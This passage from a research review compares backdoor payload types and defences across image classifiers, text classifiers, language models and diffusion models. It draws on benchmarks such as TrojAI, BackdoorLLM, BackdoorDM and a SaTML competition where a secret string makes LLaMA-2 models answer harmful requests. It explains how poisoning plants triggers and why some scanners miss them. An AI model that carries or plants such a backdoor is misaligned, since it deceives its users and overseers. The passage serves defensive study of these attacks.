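| IBD-PSC | 100.0 | 91.7 | 58.4 | 16.9 |
| CT | 99.8 | 90.7 | 54.5 | 9.3 |
| FLARE | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| MSPC | 92.9 | 84.9 | 52.8 | 12.7 |
| SCALE-UP | 87.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 20.1 |
| Activation clustering | 84.1 | 75.7 | 42.1 | 0.0 |

On an all-to-one benchmark, the top three filters are practically tied, with FLARE third. FLARE takes the lead once all-to-all attacks make up more than about 0.3% of the total. At a 10% share, it leads by eight points, but the other five filters keep their order and all score above 75%. A reader who saw only those scores could easily miss that all five nearly fail on all-to-all attacks.

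Some filters did even worse than their low scores in the last column suggest. SCALE-UP flagged 20.1% of the poisoned images but 23.1% of the clean ones, so removing the images it flagged would slightly increase the share of poisoned images. Activation clustering found almost no poisoned images and removed about 10% of the clean ones. Models retrained on the remaining images had a clean accuracy of about 84%, down from 93%. The removal rate and the drop in accuracy are both what one would expect if activation clustering had removed nearly all the clean images of one CIFAR-10 class.

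The missed images were enough to preserve the backdoor. After filtering with IBD-PSC and retraining, the all-to-all attacks still succeeded on 53–91% of triggered images. With FLARE, the highest success rate was 7.3%, for a blended trigger that had a similar effect on a model with no backdoor. FLARE's developers ran these tests, and a few entries in their results look like copying errors, but the gap between FLARE and the other defences is too wide and consistent for either to matter much.

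Source-specific attacks can also defeat filters. *Demon in the Variant* finds that adding correctly labelled triggered images from other classes to the training data makes the network represent poisoned images much more like normal ones. It concludes that activation clustering, STRIP and Neural Cleanse do not stop an attacker who does this. Its own filter, SCAn, treats each image's internal representation as the sum of two parts, one for the object's identity and one for variation such as lighting or pose. SCAn estimates the variation across all classes, then tests whether the images with a given label fit two identities better than one, as they should when a label contains both real speed-limit signs and altered stop signs.

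### Repair by fine-tuning and pruning

Hou and colleagues also applied repair methods to the same CIFAR-10 attacks. The percentages below are attack success rates averaged over the seven attacks, so lower is better.

| Repair method | All-to-one | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 84.3 |
| FLARE, then unlearning | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Neural attention distillation | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| BTI-DBF | 6.4 | 6.6 |
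| Selective amnesia | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Fine-pruning | 34.3 | 6.8 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 37.5 | 12.1 |

Here, switching from all-to-one to all-to-all attacks mostly changes how well the defences work, usually for the better, rather than how they rank. The best method and the two worst keep their ranks, and selective amnesia moves from fourth to second. Fine-pruning improves most: it left three of the all-to-one attacks with high success rates but reduced the success rate of every all-to-all attack to below 10%, while lowering clean accuracy to about 82%.

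An all-to-all backdoor may be more fragile because the model must also recognise the true class. Any clean accuracy lost in the repair therefore lowers the attack success rate too, so part of the improvement could be an effect of the measure. But fine-pruning lost only about 11 points of accuracy, much too little to explain a fall in attack success from 84% to 7%. Anti-backdoor learning's apparent gain is less certain, because its results on one attack are identical to two decimal places for the two payloads.

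*MM-BD* makes the same comparison for a single source class, with five triggers and nearly equal attack success rates before repair. Neural attention distillation reduced the average success rate to 3% for all-to-one backdoors and 4% for single-source ones. Capping each neuron's activation left it at 12% for both when 500 clean images per class were available. Retraining with the trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse left it at 54% for all-to-one and 31% for single-source, and fine-pruning left it at 75% and 67%. The four methods rank in the same order for both payloads.

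These experiments gave Neural Cleanse's repair method the true target label. In practice, a scanner has to supply that label, so the repair depends on the scanner's accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 models with the class pairs that UMD had identified, the average attack success rate fell to 11.2% or less for every payload with several targets, including all-to-all. The basic version of the repair method in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) cannot identify an all-to-all payload by itself. The paper tested a version that was given the rule that each class goes to the next, and a variant that needs no target, which worked better despite having less information.

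A repair can look effective because the model learned the backdoor poorly. On Tiny-ImageNet, fine-pruning left the success rate of Hou and colleagues' all-to-one patch attack almost unchanged at 95.7%, but cut that of the all-to-all version from 22.9% to 0.4%. That 22.9% was already far below the model's clean accuracy, so the model had never properly learned the all-to-all attack. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the payload from the effect of a poor attack.

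*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar case in networks that process information as brief pulses. Repairing the network cut an all-to-all attack's success rate from 64% to 16%, but the attack was already unstable. Doubling the share of poisoned data reduced its success rate to 12% without any defence. Another attack did not work at all in its all-to-all form.

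## Benchmarks for text and generative models

Most controlled comparisons of payloads use image classifiers with ten or more classes. Many text benchmarks use classifiers with only two classes, where most of the differences between payloads disappear. Models that generate text or images have no fixed list of classes, so their benchmarks describe a backdoor by what the model does when the trigger is present.

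### Classifiers with two classes

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and an attacker chooses "positive" as the target. The trigger can only change the output for negative reviews, because positive ones already have the target label. An all-to-one payload therefore changes labels in the same way as a source-specific payload with "negative" as its source class. The only all-to-all payload swaps the two labels.

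| Family of payloads | Two classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 2 | 4 |
| One source class, one target class | 2 | 12 |
| One target, any non-empty set of source classes | 2 | 28 |
| Every class moves, no two to the same label | 1 | 9 |

In a two-class model, searching for a source-specific trigger takes no more computation than searching for an all-to-one trigger, since there are two labels and two source-target pairs. However, Neural Cleanse's outlier test cannot work with only two classes. If the two recovered triggers have sizes 20 and 100, the median is 60 and both sizes are 40 away from it, so the anomaly index is 1/1.4826, or 0.67, for both labels. Any other two sizes give the same index, so it never reaches the test's threshold of 2. K-Arm's fixed size threshold avoids this problem, although its symmetry test could miss a label swap.

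OpenBackdoor, a 2022 toolkit with 12 attacks and 5 defences for text classifiers, mostly uses two-class datasets, which cover film reviews (SST-2), hate speech, offensive posts and spam. Its fifth dataset, AG's News, sorts news articles into four topics. OpenBackdoor classifies attacks by their trigger, the attacker's access and what the attacker releases, but not by payload. Its detection tests put triggers in texts from every class except the target, which on AG's News means an all-to-one attack from three classes. AG's News is also the only one of the five datasets on which OpenBackdoor could test a source-specific attack, such as a trigger that only turns sports articles into business articles.

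Two-class tasks can also make a weak attack look successful. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that edits a language model's weights directly. On SST-2, one LLaMA-3 model gave the attacker's label to 61% of texts with the trigger and 48% without it. On AG's News, the figures were 57% and 32%. The rates without the trigger suggest that the calculation includes texts already in the target class, which would be about half of a balanced two-class test set and a quarter of a four-class one. The ASR is higher on SST-2, but the trigger raised the rate by only 13 percentage points there, compared with 25 on AG's News.

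### TrojAI's sentiment, malware and game rounds

TrojAI moved from images to text in Round 5 (March 2021). According to NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*, the round's 1,656 training models classify film and product reviews as positive or negative. The trigger is a character, a word such as "cromulent" or a short phrase. NIST tested the triggers on 100 clean models to make sure they did not shift the sentiment by themselves.

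Some triggers have a class condition, so they work only in reviews from the source class. With two classes, this condition does not change the payload, but it may affect what the model learns, because the organisers can enforce it with correctly labelled training texts that contain the trigger. Round 5 also has spatial conditions, which restrict a trigger to the first or second half of the text.

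Other models have two triggers, each with its own source and target. If one trigger turns negative reviews positive and the other does the reverse, the attacker can flip any review by choosing the right trigger. A single trigger that swapped the two labels could also flip any review, but NIST does not list one.

A packaging error also put triggers into 47 models that NIST had listed as clean, out of 504 in the test set. If half of the test set was meant to be clean, a perfect scanner would have appeared to raise false alarms on about 19% of the models listed as clean. NIST recommends that researchers ignore Round 5 and use Round 6, which also consists of sentiment classifiers.

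Several of TrojAI's security rounds also have two classes, with models that separate harmless PDF files, Android apps or network traffic from malicious ones. Reese and colleagues explain that the organisers put triggers into harmless training examples and kept the correct labels, so the finished models let through malware that contains the trigger. These rounds and the sentiment rounds account for 5,016 models, or 26% of TrojAI's total. Scores on these models cannot show whether a scanner would handle all-to-one and source-specific backdoors differently.

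A round from August 2024 has more classes. Its models identify the packer, the program that compressed or disguised a piece of malware, and the trigger makes them more likely to answer "upx". This is an all-to-one payload. If every backdoored model had this target, as the description implies, a scanner needed to check only one label.

TrojAI came closest to a label swap in a round of 144 models that play a simple game, Colorful Memory. An agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must then turn left or right towards a matching object. The trigger is a pattern of coloured squares on the walls, and during training the agent gets a reward for the wrong turn whenever it has seen this pattern. A successfully backdoored agent therefore swaps left and right after seeing the trigger, which is an all-to-all payload over two choices. In an earlier game, LavaWorld, the trigger makes the agent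 walk into lava instead of to its goal, which is closer to all-to-one because the agent always fails in the same way.

### What replaces the payload map

A generative model takes a prompt x and produces text or a picture. The attacker's aim is still f(T(x)) ≈ π(x), where T adds the trigger, but π(x) is now a whole output instead of a label. The benchmarks contain three kinds of rule:

- **A fixed output:** π(x) is the same text or picture for every prompt.
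- **Changed behaviour on any prompt:** π(x) depends on the prompt, but every output follows a rule such as "answer the question, then add an advertisement".
- **Changed behaviour on some prompts:** the rule applies only if the prompt concerns a certain topic or object, and otherwise the model behaves normally.

In a generative model, a backdoor that always produces a fixed output resembles an all-to-one payload, and one that acts only on certain topics resembles a source-specific payload. A backdoor that changes the model's behaviour on any prompt partly resembles an all-to-all payload, because the model must still do its ordinary task to produce the right output. But its outputs share a feature that a scanner can look for, such as an advertisement, while the outputs of a classifier that shifts every label by one do not.

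### Fixed strings in the 2023 challenge and TrojAI

A language-model edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge followed in 2023. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) announced a model containing thousands of trojans, and contestants had to find the triggers. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, by a prize-winning team, reports hundreds rather than thousands and identifies the models as two sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models.

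Contestants received the harmful target texts and searched for the prompts that produced them. Each trojan pairs a specific prompt with a specific target text. The trigger is the whole prompt, so it makes little sense to ask which other inputs it affects. In the classifier notation, there is no separate input x to which T could add the trigger.

The competition used two scores. Recall measures how closely the submitted prompts match the planted ones, and the reverse-engineering attack success rate measures how well the submitted prompts produce the target text. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that high recall was much harder to achieve than a high attack success rate. The best methods reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as random sentences similar to the example triggers. Many unintended prompts also produced the target texts, and contestants could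 not easily tell these from the planted ones. The specific triggers of the 2022 challenge had reduced this problem.

TrojAI's first language-model round, in April 2024, also used fixed strings. NIST describes the models as versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This training made the triggers easy to find. In an example from Reese and colleagues, the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model always continued "mercury" with the other two words because the phrase appeared so often in the poisoned data. A scanner could recover the trigger by giving the model single words and looking for unusually confident continuations. This works whatever the payload is, as long as the model has learned to predict the trigger itself.

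### Changed behaviour on any prompt

For later models, the TrojAI organisers kept fixed trigger phrases but made the response depend on the question. In one trojan, the model answers correctly and then advertises a fictional product related to the question. The organisers used a Llama model to write a poisoned version of the answers in an instruction dataset, and trained models on both versions. The backdoored model invented advertisements that were not in its training data.

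As described, this trojan works on any question that contains the trigger. A scanner that looks for wrong answers or for a particular string would miss it. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists two instruction-model rounds from October 2024, one for detection and one for removal, and no rounds after December 2024. The detection round had 11 training models and 136 test models, so contestants had few examples of backdoored models to learn from.

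*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine-learning security, for which the organisers trained five copies of LLaMA-2 to refuse harmful requests. The training used people's judgements about which of two answers was better. In a quarter of the data, the organisers added a secret string to the question and marked the harmful answer as better. The finished models refuse harmful requests unless the prompt ends with the secret string, which works on any prompt.

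A jailbreak backdoor of this kind resembles a backdoor in a two-class classifier, where all-to-one and source-specific attacks coincide. The string turns refusals into answers but should make little difference to harmless questions, which the model answers anyway. An attacker targeting every prompt would therefore train much the same backdoor as one targeting only the prompts that the model refuses. The comparison with a classifier is loose because "answer the question" covers many different outputs, and the competition's rules banned strings that always produced the same harmful text.

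Contestants had to find a string for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model gave each answer a safety score, and a team's result was the sum of its average scores on the five models, so lower was better. The total was 12.0 without any string and −37.7 with the organisers' strings. The best of the 12 teams, TML, reached −33.4, followed by Krystof Mitka with −29.7 and the third team with −20.4. Mitka recovered one secret string exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

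The top two teams compared each token's embedding across the five models and looked for tokens whose embeddings had changed unusually. This search for candidate triggers does not depend on the payload, but it requires several models with the same origin and different triggers. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have such models.

The competition's scoring, however, depends on a universal backdoor. In the first model, the secret string lowered the average safety score by 14.9 points on the validation questions, while random strings lowered it by 3.3. If the secret string had worked only on one topic that made up 5% of the questions, it would have lowered the average by about 0.7, and random strings would have looked more harmful than the real trigger. By the same calculation, this would happen in three of the other four models. A search that averages over all prompts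 has the same weakness as Neural Cleanse's search over images of every class.

### BackdoorLLM: different targets for the same triggers

BackdoorLLM covers eight attacks and several kinds of target. Its largest comparison trains five types of trigger into four language models. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

| What the trigger should make the model do | With trigger | Without trigger |
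|---|---|---|
| Misclassify the sentiment of a text | 98 | 55 |
| Write with a chosen sentiment about a topic | 48 | 2 |
| Refuse to answer | 85 | 1 |
| Answer harmful requests | 87 | 34 |

Refusal is a fixed output, and the trigger accounts for nearly all of its success rate. Jailbreaking succeeds at a similar rate, but the models answered about a third of harmful requests even without the trigger.

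A trigger that works well for one target can work poorly for another. One based on the year "2024" made the larger LLaMA-2 model refuse 93% of the time but steered its sentiment only 13% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that a number has too little meaning for the model to connect it with a sentiment.

Most of these triggers should work on any prompt for the task. The exception is virtual prompt injection (VPI), an attack whose trigger depends on the topic. For example, an attacker could make a model write negatively about OpenAI but behave normally on other subjects. VPI is the benchmark's closest equivalent to a source-specific payload, although the topic is both the source condition and the trigger. VPI's success rate at steering sentiment ranged from 14% to 82% across the four models.

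The benchmark also compares six defences on refusal and jailbreaking, using the smaller LLaMA-2 model. These are average attack success rates, so lower is better:

| Defence | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 84 |
| CleanGen | 0.1 | 42 |
| CROW | 5 | 86 |
| Changed decoding settings | 18 | 84 |
| Pruning | 27 | 86 |
| Fine-tuning | 38 | 84 |
| Quantisation (less precise weights) | 82 | 83 |

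The paper's defence comparison lists a 96% jailbreaking rate without a defence. But the five results behind that average are identical to those for sentiment misclassification, so they were probably copied by mistake. The table instead uses the 84% rate from the paper's comparison of attacks.

CROW, which trains a model to keep its internal states consistent from layer to layer, almost eliminates the refusal backdoor but does not reduce jailbreaking. Only CleanGen, which replaces words to which a second model assigns a much lower probability, helps with both. With CleanGen, the backdoored models still answered 42% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but they answered 34% even without the trigger, so CleanGen removed more than four-fifths of the trigger's effect.

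A benchmark with only refusal backdoors would therefore make most of these defences look useful. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so the results do not show that fixed outputs are always easier to remove. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training, which would make jailbreaking easier whether or not the backdoor survived.

### BackdoorDM: five targets for image generators

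Diffusion models produce pictures by removing noise step by step, often following a text prompt. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, sort backdoors in these models by five types of target. With the trigger present, the model does one of the following:

- **ImageFix:** it produces a fixed picture.
- **ImagePatch:** it adds a fixed pattern to the picture.
- **ObjectAdd:** it adds an object, such as a zebra beside a dog.
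- **ObjectRep:** it replaces one object with another, such as a dog with a cat.
- **StyleAdd:** it changes the style, for example to black and white.

The benchmark has nine attacks and four defences. For most target types, it uses GPT-4o's answers to questions about each picture to measure, as percentages, how often the attacker's change appears and how much of the rest of the prompt the picture still shows.

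| Target type | Attack | Attack success | Other content kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImagePatch | BadT2I | 99.6 | 89.7 |
| ImagePatch | BiBadDiff | 34.1 | 25.7 |
| StyleAdd | RickRolling | 96.3 | 65.9 |
| StyleAdd | BadT2I | 91.3 | 90.7 |
| ObjectRep | RickRolling | 96.8 | 5.5 |
| ObjectRep | Textual inversion | 88.7 | 30.3 |
| ObjectRep | EvilEdit | 61.1 | 85.3 |
| ObjectRep | DreamBooth | 51.3 | 60.2 |
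| ObjectRep | BadT2I | 40.3 | 82.2 |

For ImageFix, the benchmark measures the average squared difference between the generated picture and the attacker's target picture. All five versions came close, with errors from 0.001 to 0.095. The paper illustrates ObjectAdd with examples but gives no scores for it.

BadT2I allows the clearest comparison because the benchmark tests it with three types of target. It almost always adds a patch or changes the style, but it replaces a dog with a cat only 40% of the time. Lin and colleagues suggest that a target is harder to achieve when it conflicts with the prompt. Replacing the dog with a cat conflicts with a prompt that asks for a dog, but making the image black and white doesn't.

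ObjectRep is the only type whose definition usually limits the backdoor to certain prompts, those that mention the chosen object. Replacing dogs with cats resembles a payload with one source class and one target class, but it is less precise in RickRolling's version, which keeps only 5.5% of the other content. A request for a dog on a beach would probably produce a cat and no beach, which is closer to a fixed output than to a precise replacement. Similarly, some source-specific image backdoors turned out to affect most other classes.

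The type of target also affects which signs a defence can use. Normally, each word of a prompt directs the model's attention to a different part of the picture. Lin and colleagues found that an ImageFix trigger made these attention patterns alike, but an ObjectRep attack left them distinct, probably because replacing one object leaves the other words with their usual roles. A detector that looked for similar attention patterns could therefore detect ImageFix attacks well but miss ObjectRep attacks.

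Lin and colleagues contrast their five target types with the single type they count for classifiers, misclassification, which includes all-to-one, all-to-all and source-specific payloads. Their types describe how the output changes, whereas a classifier's payload also specifies which inputs it affects. An attacker could apply the black-and-white style to every prompt or only to prompts about dogs, and both would be StyleAdd. BackdoorDM systematically varies how the output changes, but not which inputs are affected.

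### Where the comparison with classifiers fails

A scanner for a classifier can try every source class in turn, though this may take a long time. There is no complete list of prompt topics to try, however, and one prompt can belong to several. Reese and colleagues describe an attack by Grimes and colleagues in which a whole subject, such as computer science, acts as the trigger. No single phrase activates this backdoor, so in a search for a secret string, like the one at SaTML, there is no specific string to find.

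It is also harder to tell whether a backdoor stays within its intended topic. BackdoorLLM reports success with and without the trigger, and BackdoorDM adds a measure of how much of the prompt survives. Neither reports a separate score for prompts that contain the trigger but should be unaffected. Source-specific image backdoors were easier to detect when the trigger also affected images from other classes, so without such a score a benchmark could overstate how well a defence finds backdoors limited to one topic.

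The language-model benchmarks also lack an equivalent of the label swap. BackdoorLLM has triggers that make a model refuse requests and others that make it answer harmful ones, but it does not describe a trigger that does both, depending on the request.
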